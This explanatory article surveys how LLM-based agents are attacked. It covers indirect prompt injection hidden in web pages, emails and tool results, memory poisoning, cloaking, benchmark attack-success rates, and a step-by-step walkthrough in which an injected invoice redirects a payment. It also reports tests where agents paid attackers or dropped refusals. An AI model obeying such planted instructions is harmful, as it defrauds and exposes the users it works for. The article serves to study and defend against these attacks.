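# Attack surfaces of LLM-based autonomous agents

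## How an agent differs from a single prompt

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An autonomous agent adds a second program that carries out actions the LLM chooses, using tools, which are any functions the agent can call, such as sending mail, running code or opening a web page. The result of each action goes back to the LLM as text, and the LLM chooses the next action. These agents write software, fill in web forms and handle routine tasks for office workers, often with nobody watching each step.

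A system's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can put something in, take something out or change what the system does. An agent has a much larger attack surface than an LLM that answers one question and stops, and attackers have four main routes into it. Environment manipulation changes what the agent observes so that it acts for the attacker. Internal-state tampering is the unauthorised reading or altering of what the agent keeps between runs. Adaptation hijacking steers how a deployed agent learns, so that it learns the behaviour the attacker wants. Fragile agent logic is planning and control that can fail or vary from run to run, sometimes without an attacker.

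### The loop, step by step

The simplest LLM program sends one prompt and shows the response. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) represents the response as f(p), where f is the model and p is the prompt, which combines an instruction with data.

    answer = f(instruction + data)

In a translation service, for example, the instruction is "translate this page", the data is the page, and a person reads the result. If someone has tampered with the page, the damage is limited to a bad translation.

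Suppose a small firm has an office assistant agent that reads supplier mail, pays invoices and keeps notes on each supplier. On Friday, the manager asks it to pay whatever is due.

1. The program assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, and any notes that look relevant. The context window is all the text the model can read at that moment.
2. The model reads the context and picks an action, here "open the inbox".
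3. The program makes the tool call, and the mail server returns a list of messages. Whatever a tool call returns, and the model then reads, is an observation.
4. The program updates the assistant's memory if there is something to keep, such as a supplier's new phone number.
5. The action and the observation join the context, and the model decides what to do next: open an invoice, look up an account number, send the payment.

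The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the program hits a step limit. Write C for context, M for memory, a for action and o for observation, with t counting the steps:

    Cₜ   = instructions + request + recall(Mₜ) + a₁ + o₁ + … + aₜ₋₁ + oₜ₋₁
    aₜ   ~ f(Cₜ)
    oₜ   = environment(aₜ)
    Mₜ₊₁ = update(Mₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The plus signs join pieces of text. The ~ means the program usually draws the action at random from the model's probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions. A session is one continuous run. When it ends, the program clears C but keeps M and the rest of the agent's persistent state: its settings, credentials, files describing its identity and role, and skills, which are stored procedures it loads for particular kinds of task.

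Each line of that notation corresponds to an opportunity for attackers that the translation service did not offer. An outsider can insert text into the translation service only through the page. In the loop, every o is text from outside, and much of it comes from sources no person chose in advance, because the agent decides which mail to open and which links to follow. Tools also add their own text, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in the tool descriptions an agent reads.

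The effects also last, because an observation from step 1 is still in the context at step 20, and anything that reaches M is still there a month later. Chu describes a crafted document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search. The document silently corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and the consequences appear weeks later in an unrelated session. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a hostile input alters the agent's reasoning, the resulting decision changes memory or calls a tool, the tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later observes that change and acts on it.

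Baek and colleagues point out that many failures of a standalone model end at its output unless a person or another program acts on it. The office assistant, by contrast, sends a payment before anyone reads its output. Reading the text of the action first would not always help. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm an agent does lies in the relation between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. A call that sends 4,800 euros to an account looks the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each permitted. The assistant's job includes looking up bank details and sending mail, but doing one after the other can leak the firm's records.

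Random sampling helps attackers because the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and a tester learns little from a single clean run.

### Four surfaces in one office assistant

| Surface | Place in the loop | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Environment manipulation | The observations, o | A stranger sends a false invoice, or edits a web page that the assistant opens to check a supplier |
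| Internal-state tampering | The memory, M, and the rest of the persistent state | An intruder reads the stored bank login, or changes an account number in the notes |
| Adaptation hijacking | The update step, where experience turns into rules and skills | An attacker sends a run of small, genuine-looking invoices until the assistant writes itself a rule to skip the check for that sender |
| Fragile agent logic | The model's choices, a, and the program that runs the loop | The bank's reply times out and the assistant pays the same invoice twice |

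These surfaces overlap, and real attacks cross from one to another. Suppose an email or web page announces that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant reads it (environment manipulation) and saves the new account number in its notes. The notes are now false, which is memory poisoning, a form of internal-state tampering, although the attacker never touched them directly. Over the following months the assistant pays the false account several times, nobody complains, and it writes a rule that payments to this supplier need no confirmation. The attacker has now hijacked its adaptation too. The four categories describe where an attack takes hold, and a long attack may fall under all of them.

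Surveys mostly classify attacks by the component they hit, but they divide the components differently. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) sorts 85 papers into perception, brain, action and interaction. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses perception, cognition, memory and action. Environment manipulation fits fairly well under perception in both schemes. Adaptation hijacking doesn't fit any single category, because poisoned experience enters through perception, is stored in memory and causes harm during planning.

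Chu's survey gets closer by adding time. It combines seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, with four timescales, one of which covers attacks that build up across sessions through writes to memory. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) organises 247 papers around the flow of information, delegated authority and persistent state. This makes authority a theme of its own, whereas the fourfold division spreads it over all the surfaces. Baek and colleagues allow each threat several labels, for the component it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it breaks and the kind of agent it has been tested on. Because the categories overlap so much, this seems the most accurate approach, though not the easiest to remember.

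Unlike Chu's, the fourfold division leaves out governance and the backdoors that an attacker can train into a model's weights. But it includes failures that need no attacker, which a survey of papers on attacks will tend to miss.

Research is uneven whichever scheme one uses. Hossain and colleagues classify 66% of the papers they reviewed under the perception layer and 4.7% under the action layer. Ling and colleagues find that prompt injection and tool-call hijacking dominate the literature. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions. The evidence on malicious web pages is therefore probably much better than the evidence on malicious content stored in an agent's memory.

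### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate. A well-written database program sends the command through one channel and the customer's name through another, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. Exploiting programs that mix the two is called SQL injection, after the language used for database queries, and programmers have long known how to prevent it.

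LLMs have no such second channel. The model receives tokens (words and pieces of words) in one sequence and predicts the next token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) says an agent's sequence contains system instructions, the user's queries, the dialogue so far, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Developers mark these parts with role tags, which label text as, for example, the user's or a tool's output. The tags are also tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The models may have misidentified the text's role, or identified it correctly and ignored the ranking of roles. The paper's own tests favour the first explanation, because the degree of role confusion predicted which injections succeeded.

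In December 2025 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same contrast with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It said that detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data and marking the data as data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks it. The agency prefers to think of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that another party induces to use its authority on that party's behalf. For example, the sender of an invoice has no access to the firm's bank account but could exploit the office assistant's access.

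This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this kind of attack, the attacker places instructions, called the payload, in content the agent will read instead of typing them into the user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) set out the idea when most work assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. The paper showed that an attacker with no connection to an application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and it demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. In the office assistant example, the manager's request is innocent, but the payload might be in the body of an invoice, in white text on a white page, or on a supplier's website.

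Researchers disagree about whether developers can ever train a firm boundary into a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts that delimiters, role labels and written warnings create no hard security boundary, but presents better separation as a research programme that includes typed regions of context and models that learn to respect labels such as "untrusted document". *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* rejects the idea that training can make actions safe. It argues for enforcing limits outside the model when the agent acts, and for giving each agent only the authority its task needs.

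The invoice example suggests that both are partly right. A model that reliably treated email as data would ignore an email telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. But if an email gives a false account number, the assistant has to use data from the email to do its job, and the context may not show whether the manager would have approved that account. Only a check outside the model can catch the second attack, such as a bank rule that blocks payments to new accounts until a person confirms them.

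### Threat models and attack success rates

A threat model specifies what an attacker can read, write and know. The office assistant needs different threat models for a stranger who can only send mail, a bookkeeper who can edit the notes and a manager who asks for something criminal, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) draws its main distinction between malicious users, who talk to the agent directly, and external attackers, who reach it through web content, data sources or tool results. It also considers what the attacker can observe. Someone who can watch the agent's logs, or who knows which model and memory system it uses, can tune an attack that would otherwise depend on guesswork.

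Studies then report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the harmful outcome occurs, as the study defines that outcome. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that ranking these rates rarely works because what a rate estimates depends on the criterion for success, the range of goals the attacker pursues, the conditions of the attack and how many tries count as one attempt.

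Their main example comes from jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a chatbot out of its refusals. One published comparison gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, on the same Llama 2 model. But the new method drew 392 answers for every harmful request and kept the best, while the older one got a single answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

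    1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 chat model on a high-randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88% on that model, though under a different judge. These are old chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent. If each false invoice has a 1% chance of fooling the office assistant, a sender who submits fifty has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

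Whoever or whatever scores the attempts brings in a further distortion. Researchers often use another LLM as the judge, and the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

    (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each system scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, only because it errs in different directions on the two.

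The attacker's position can matter more than any of this. Li and colleagues tested commercial web agents, including Anthropic's Computer Use, with a malicious website that asked for credit card details. When the agent reached the site through a Reddit post, it gave up the data in all 10 trials. When it was given the link directly, it gave up nothing in 10 trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing only the direct link would have missed the vulnerability.

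Small samples are a problem when differences are smaller, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the warning that they produce wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Comparing figures is much more reliable within one study that uses the same tasks, number of attempts and judge than across two studies. Even within one study, the judge may treat two systems unequally.

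### The same model with and without the loop

Comparing a model with an agent built on that same model holds most things fixed. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model ten harmful requests, three times each, in each of two setups, as a plain chatbot and inside OpenHands, an open-source agent platform that lets a model operate a web browser. The paper's example is a request for a phishing email that would coax personal information out of a named person. The researchers graded the behaviour on a five-level scale rather than as pass or fail.

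The chatbot clearly refused every time. The agent clearly refused in 16 of 30 runs (53.3%) and completed the harmful task in 10 (33.3%). The paper's headline figure, that the agent follows malicious requests 46.6% of the time, counts every run without a clear refusal, including some in which the agent did not complete the harmful task.

To find out why, Chiang and colleagues added the agent's components to the plain model and watched the rate of clear refusals change. They single out three features of the design:

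- The goal sits in the system prompt. Chatbots normally keep that part of the context for the developer's general guidelines, but agents often copy the user's task into it so that the task stays in view over many steps. Safety training, the researchers suggest, did not prepare the model for harmful requests in that position.
- The agent generates actions one at a time. Filling in an address field is harmless, and so is clicking "send", and a model that deals with each step separately may never confront the purpose of the whole. A plan written out in advance would show it.
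- The agent reads a running history of its own actions and observations, which the paper calls the event stream. Over several rounds of trial and error it can drift into something it would have turned down at the start.

The researchers also suspected other causes. OpenHands paraphrases the user's goal before passing it to the model, which can soften a harmful request. Mock websites, which many such tests use, may also look fake enough for the model to treat the task as fiction. If so, the tests don't accurately measure how the agent would behave on the real web.

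The design is good, but the sample is small. If the thirty runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 46.6% would run from about 30% to 64%, but three runs share each request, so the real uncertainty is larger. The chatbot had no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to roughly one in ten. The gap is therefore real for this model on this platform, but its size is very uncertain. The attacker here is also the user, so the experiment measures how the loop weakens a model's refusals, not whether a stranger's web page can take over the agent.

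*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports that 7% of harmful requests succeeded when the open model QwQ-32B was used alone, but that the same model mostly stopped refusing inside an agent that researches a topic and writes a report. Giving the standalone model web access, role prompts and long examples made it more harmful, but never as harmful as the full agent, so the multi-step process itself seems to add to the harm.

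*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) offers two explanations for why an agent may not refuse, both from earlier research on chatbots. The first is that the agent's goal of completing its task competes with refusing. The second is that its inputs come in forms that the safety training never covered. The survey also records agents that refuse and then go ahead anyway, a pattern called "inconsistent rejection".

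Newer models can still have this problem. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they ran as agents without a separate safety-reasoning step. With that step, and with refusal added as an action the agent could choose, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed nearly all the harmless ones. Some of the increase may come from adding the refusal action, because an agent without one has no easy way to refuse. Still, the results suggest that the design of the agent loop causes much of the weakness, and that developers can fix that part.

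The best evidence against a general rule that agents are less safe is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a test of six models from February 2026 with more than 60,000 scored answers and a preregistered analysis plan. Wrapping the models in a reason-and-act loop or a multi-agent team changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. A third wrapper, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls and then merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. However, it also dropped the multiple-choice options from most of those calls, and that change of format can shift scores on its own.

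Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but gave the models no malicious tasks, so the result does not contradict Chiang and colleagues. It is still evidence against blaming the loop itself. The averages also mask large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting wrapper made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

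## Web pages planted to steer agents

Anyone can publish a web page, and an agent that searches the web reads pages nobody has vetted for it. Researchers have known since 2023 that attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in a page. In the same week of April 2026, two security teams published evidence of what people actually plant.

### Google's scan of the web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the English-speaking web with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Most of these pages are static, and they include blogs, forums and comment sections. The archive holds little social media, because its crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

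A simple search for injection phrases mostly turned up research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web injections with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples. A phrase search could easily flag that warning as an attack.

Google therefore filtered the pages in three steps. A pattern search picked out pages with well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page. Google's Gemini model then classified the apparent intent of each passage and judged whether it fitted the rest of the document or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results. Most of what remained fell into six kinds:

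- pranks, such as an invisible note that tells an assistant to change its tone
- guidance meant to help readers, such as a request that AI summaries add some context
- search optimisation, which pushes assistants to recommend one business over its rivals
- deterrents, most of which simply ask agents to stay away, though one lured them to a page that streams text forever
- attempts to steal data
- commands that would delete the files on the user's machine

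Google calls only the last two malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) also counts search optimisation and deterrents as malicious, which makes the problem look bigger than in Google's own account.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the category could have grown from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The category also includes text that looks malicious but probably isn't serious. Google describes its example of data theft as a website author's experiment, and says most of the destructive commands seemed to be experiments or pranks by individuals. It saw few advanced attacks, and little sign that anyone was using the data-theft techniques researchers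 had published in 2025. The increase is reasonable evidence that more people are trying such attacks, but not that more agents are being harmed.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for injections. Its software flagged pages containing any of four common phrases, and Sewani analyses ten of the results in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

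| Purpose | What the payload would have an agent do | Where it sat on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (2 pages) | Send $5,000 through a PayPal link; pay through a Stripe donation link | A comment in the page's code; metadata |
| Deletion (1) | Delete a directory that appears to hold backups | Ordinary visible text |
| Theft of keys (1) | Reveal a secret API key, which gives a program access to a service | A comment in the code |
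| Suppression of content (2) | Refuse to discuss the page, supposedly for copyright reasons; give a generic refusal | A hidden element; a comment in the code |
| Promotion or altered output (3) | Send users to the site; recommend the author's consulting work; change what the agent writes | One-pixel text; a hidden footer; a visually hidden paragraph |
| Unauthorised navigation (1) | Open an administration page | A comment in the code |

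Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several look more like jokes. The copyright payload asks for a poem about corn instead of an answer, and the one promoting its author's consulting work also asks for the word "cows" to be repeated. One of the suppression payloads is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody reads the code. The key-theft payload mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

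The $5,000 payload is harder to dismiss because it gives an exact amount, a working payment service and the steps for completing the transfer. Sewani considers it ready for immediate use. These details are good evidence of what its author wanted, but they don't show that any agent paid. Sewani claims in the conclusion that every case ends with a real-world action, yet the report doesn't document any agent following the instructions.

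The two teams also differ on how organised this activity is. Google found limited sophistication, while Sewani argues that similar wording across several sites suggests organised tooling, although people copying the same joke or blog post would also produce similar wording. Help Net Security concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, which seems right for April.

### What a person sees and what an agent reads

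People see a web page as the browser displays it, but many agents read the page's code or its accessibility tree, a structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. An attacker can therefore hide text where an agent can read it but a person looking at the page can't see it.

The easiest methods use ordinary web design. An author can make text the same colour as the background, shrink it to a single pixel, move it off the screen or mark it as not for display. The author can also put text in code comments or screen-reader labels. If the office assistant opens a supplier's page to check an address, the manager looking at it might see only the address, while the assistant also reads a paragraph about where to send payments.

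Whether instructions hidden in a page reach the model depends on how the agent's program prepares the page. A program that strips out comments will never show them to the model, and an agent that works only from screenshots won't see off-screen text. But instructions can also be hidden in images. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, reviews experiments in which researchers encoded instructions in small changes to an image's pixels. People don't notice the changes, but a model that processes images can pick up the instructions. Other researchers have built font files that make a page display different characters from those in its code.

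A site can also serve agents a different page from the one people see, a technique called cloaking. Spammers have long used it to deceive search engines. In the version that Franklin and colleagues describe, a script on the server checks the visitor's browser settings, network address, behaviour and any traces of automation software. If the visitor looks like an agent, the server sends a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains an injection. If the agent's owner later opens the link to investigate, the server sends the clean page.

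Cloaking limits what the April scans can show. Common Crawl stores whatever a site sends to its crawler, and a site that targets shopping agents has no reason to send that crawler the payload. Scripts can also add text after the page loads, which an archive of static pages may miss. As a result, the scans probably underrepresent careful attackers.

Franklin and colleagues cite a test in which instructions hidden in the code of 280 static web pages changed 15% to 29% of the resulting summaries, depending on the model. Changing a summary is much less serious than stealing a password, and this result doesn't show that hidden text can do the latter.

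### Manipulation without instructions

An attacker can steer an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to find the cheapest invoicing software, and a comparison site lists a falsely low price for one product. The assistant recommends that product while following only the manager's instructions.

The simplest planted pages contain false facts. The security company Zscaler found a live site impersonating DeBank, a cryptocurrency platform. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two of the models Zscaler tested rated the fake site as legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison.

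Slanted framing needn't contain a false statement. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a page that keeps calling a product "the industry-standard solution" in the hope that an agent's summary will do the same. They cite several experiments showing that models are open to this kind of influence. Models judged identical text differently when researchers changed the name of its author. The word "more" or "less" in an arithmetic problem pushed models' answers in that direction, even though the correct answer stayed the same. Shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries within the same budget after reading distressing stories. The experiments don't show that anyone has used this weakness to change what agents buy on the open web.

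Misleading interface elements can deceive agents that operate a screen. A web page can display a box that looks like an operating system message, and an agent may treat it as one. Franklin and colleagues cite tests in which pop-ups diverted agents from their tasks, though a person would ignore them, and others in which fake phone notifications succeeded up to 93% of the time. Some of these elements contain commands, but others, such as a false "Download" button, can work without them.

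A filter that looks for commands, such as imperative verbs, sentences addressed to an AI or phrases about ignoring instructions, misses most of this. A false price has the same grammar as a true one, so the filter would have to know the real price to catch it. Slanted framing may not contain any false sentences. Training the model to treat the page strictly as data would not help either, as with the false account number in the supplier's email.

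Checking a claim against an independent source looks more promising, and the DeBank result supports this. Franklin and colleagues also propose reputation scores for websites and citations that users can check. Both would help with a strange claim on an unknown site, but less with a flattering article that somebody paid a reputable site to publish.

The April studies do not show how common such manipulation is, because both teams selected pages by their command-like phrases. Marketing is also hard to distinguish from an attack. Franklin and colleagues define a trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent, but it is rarely clear from a page why its author wrote it.

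### The six categories of AI Agent Traps

Franklin and colleagues sort traps by the part of the agent, or of its surroundings, that they affect.

| Category | Target | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in text that the browser doesn't display | Planted pages on the live web; laboratory tests |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording that tilts a summary | Mostly laboratory tests |
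| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in documents that the agent consults | Laboratory tests |
| Behavioural control | Actions | An email that makes an office assistant leak private data | Planted pages with payment and deletion commands; demonstrations by researchers |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A fake financial report that sets off a wave of automated selling | Mostly theory, simulations and comparisons with markets |
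| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | Output that wears down a reviewer until they approve anything | Mostly theory |

Even for the first and fourth categories, field evidence shows only that the pages exist. Evidence that agents follow the instructions on them comes largely from tests.

The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others. Franklin went further on X, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps*, claiming that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. His claim is defensible if a simulation counts. In one that the paper cites, a hostile image placed in a single agent's memory spread through conversations until almost all the agents misbehaved. But some of the paper's other support for systemic traps comes from cases that didn't involve LLM agents, such as the 2010 "Flash Crash",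 in which trading algorithms amplified one large sell order, and fake users of navigation apps who steered drivers into a traffic jam.

Arslan's *AI Agent Traps* (September 2026), which shares its title with the paper by Franklin and colleagues, applies the same six categories to 20 real incidents and concludes that behavioural control and systemic traps now drive most critical breaches. Twenty selected incidents can show that attacks in a category occur in practice, but not what share of breaches they account for. The categories also overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, so another analyst could sort the same incidents differently.

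### From a planted page to a loss

A planted page does harm only if several things happen in turn. An agent has to visit the page, its program has to pass the payload to the model, the model has to obey, and the agent needs the means to carry out the action. For a single page,

    expected successes = agent visits × P(model receives the payload) × P(model obeys) × P(action goes through)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The April studies counted and described pages, and measured none of these four quantities.

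*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, SC Media's article on Zscaler's July 2026 work, describes a site that claimed to offer a Python library. Human visitors saw a demand to pay for a developer key. Off-screen text gave agents step-by-step instructions and code for paying the supposed licence fee in cryptocurrency.

The attacker had packed the page with search terms, and Zscaler found it among the top results for a search that included the library's name. It is much easier to rank for a specific name than for a general programming question, so this ranking is weak evidence of how many agents would come across the page by chance.

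Zscaler then built a test agent with a web browser and a payment tool, gave it considerable freedom in choosing its tools, and ran it on 26 models in an isolated environment. Four of the models (15%) paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.3 70B. The test shows that the attack can work on a model that receives the text and has the means to act. The 15% is not an estimate of how many agents in use would pay, because some models have far more users than others and many agents have no wallet.

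The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the attacker kept it small to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding agents' spending limits. Zscaler linked the attacker to a GitHub account and found ten code repositories connected with similar sites, some of which demanded payment to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The operation is small but better organised than anything the April studies established.

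The evidence that the campaigns had victims is much weaker. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so the payments may be unrelated to the site. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless says the campaigns caused financial losses. The wallet evidence doesn't support that claim, and the entry labels its summary as AI-generated.

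There is better evidence that criminals are preparing such attacks. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, said that sellers on closed forums were advertising injection generators from about $150 a month, with versions for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Some criminals also planned to hide payloads in advertisements, which could put them on respectable sites through no fault of the owners. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that agents would read the hidden text in one sample PDF.

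Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports on the security company Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums between February and August. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67%. The figure combines all three topics and counts mentions, so it could rise without any new attacks.

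Proofpoint's clearest case from the live web is a scam page, found by Unit 42, with hidden prompts meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scam itself was still aimed at people. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to change their methods because deceiving people still works well and there aren't yet enough agents worth attacking. It expects more criminals to switch as companies deploy more agents.

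## Injected tool results in multi-step tasks

To test how agents respond to injected tool results, researchers build simulated workplaces, plant a payload where one of the agent's tools will return it, and compare what the agent did with what its user asked for. *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, became a common reference point for this kind of test. It has four handwritten domains with injection points chosen in advance, and an average task takes about four steps.

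Two successors are more ambitious. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) copies the interfaces of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses environments written by language models, and its tasks take more than 15 steps on average. In longer tasks, an injection in an early result can influence more later tool calls.

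### How the tests work

A test of the office assistant might use a small program with a mailbox, a supplier list and a bank account. The program is stateful, meaning it keeps every change, so if the assistant pays 4,800 euros, a later call returns the lower balance. The user's task is harmless, such as paying this week's invoices. The attacker can write in one place, perhaps the body of an incoming email. When the assistant stops, a script checks the final state to see whether the assistant did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

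Mou and colleagues define these parts formally:

    e  = ⟨E, R, T⟩
    τ  = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) ~ A(q, e)
    e′ = Inject(e, ℓ, δ)
    τ′ ~ A(q, e′)

The agent's environment consists of its contents (emails, suppliers, balances), the rules for how actions change them, and the tools. Given a request, the agent alternates between actions and observations. The attacker inserts an instruction somewhere in the environment, and the agent then handles the same request in the altered environment. The attack succeeds if the inserted instruction makes the agent take an unintended or unsafe action through a tool. The attacker can't change the request, the system instructions, the tools' code or the model.

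A location is useful to the attacker only if a tool can write free text there and the agent reads that text during its task. ToolHazard's automated attacker finds these locations by studying the tools' code and watching the agent do the task without interference. It also has the same tools as the agent, which makes it considerably stronger than an outsider who can only send email.

Mou and colleagues considered 51 environments for the benchmark and kept only the 28 that had a usable location for an injected payload. Their success rates therefore apply only to cases where a payload reaches the model.

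For scoring, a language model splits each task into K conditions and writes a small program to check each one:

    score = (number of conditions the final state meets) / K

No LLM judge is used when the agent runs, which avoids the judging errors that can distort other studies, but a mistake in a check would still affect every score. An attack that meets half its conditions can count as half a success, whereas DTap counts an attack only if it fully achieves its goal. For this reason alone, a 40% rate in one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 40% in the other.

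### One injected result, followed through a task

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. Without an attack, the task takes four tool calls: list the mail, open the invoice, look up the supplier's account in the firm's records, and pay. In a passage added to the invoice email, the attacker claims that the supplier's record is out of date, gives a new account number, and tells the assistant to correct the record before paying.

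1. The assistant lists the mail. The result contains only senders and subject lines.
2. It opens the invoice. The observation now contains the amount due and the attacker's passage.
3. The plan changes. The model had been about to look up the account, but it now decides to edit the supplier's record first and copies in the attacker's number. The tool confirms the edit.
4. The assistant returns to its original plan and looks up the supplier's account. The firm's own database returns the attacker's number.
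5. It pays the right amount under the right supplier's name and tells the manager that the invoice is settled.

The injected text has to influence only one decision. From step 4 on, the false number comes from a source the firm trusts, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions in that result would find none. The manager also gets the report she expected.

ToolHazard's results suggest that agents often serve both parties in this way. Under one style of attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro met an average of 81.7% of the conditions for the user's tasks and 63.2% of those for the attacker's. These figures add up to 145%, so the agent must have made progress on both tasks in at least 45% of the runs. Mou and colleagues conclude that attacks consistently damage ordinary work. GPT-4.1's score on user tasks fell from 78.6% to 41.3% under one attack, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never lost more than three points.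 A user who watches only for poor work would probably notice some attacks on GPT-4.1 and very few on Gemini.

An attacker can also spread the instructions over several tool results. In one DTap example, a calendar note contains an instruction to work through a to-do list in a shared document. One item is to change the user's emergency contact, and another is to send a deposit to that contact. Each request looks like routine office work, but an agent that carries out both sends the deposit to the attacker.

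Attacks succeeded more often when the agent met them early in its task, perhaps because more of the task was left to redirect. They also succeeded more often when they were in the last field of a tool's result. Results in free text were riskier than results in structured formats such as JSON, where labels and brackets separate the fields. Mou and colleagues tested timing and placement with only one style of attack, so other styles might behave differently.

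### What ToolHazard and DTap measured

ToolHazard has 87 tasks, 28 environments and 512 tools. Mou and colleagues wrapped the attacker's instruction in six styles of text and tested them on seven models. Earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, also used the "basic combined" style.

| Model | Success rate, basic combined | Success rates, five other styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 33% to 59% |
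| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 30% to 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 23% to 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 33% to 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 40% to 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 19% to 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 14% to 43% |

Against GPT-5, the other five styles succeeded at least 28 times as often as the older style, so a test using only the older style would make the model seem nearly immune. Developers may have trained their models on well-known attacks, or the old wording may be easy to spot. In either case, a low success rate for a familiar attack is weak evidence that an unfamiliar one will also fail.

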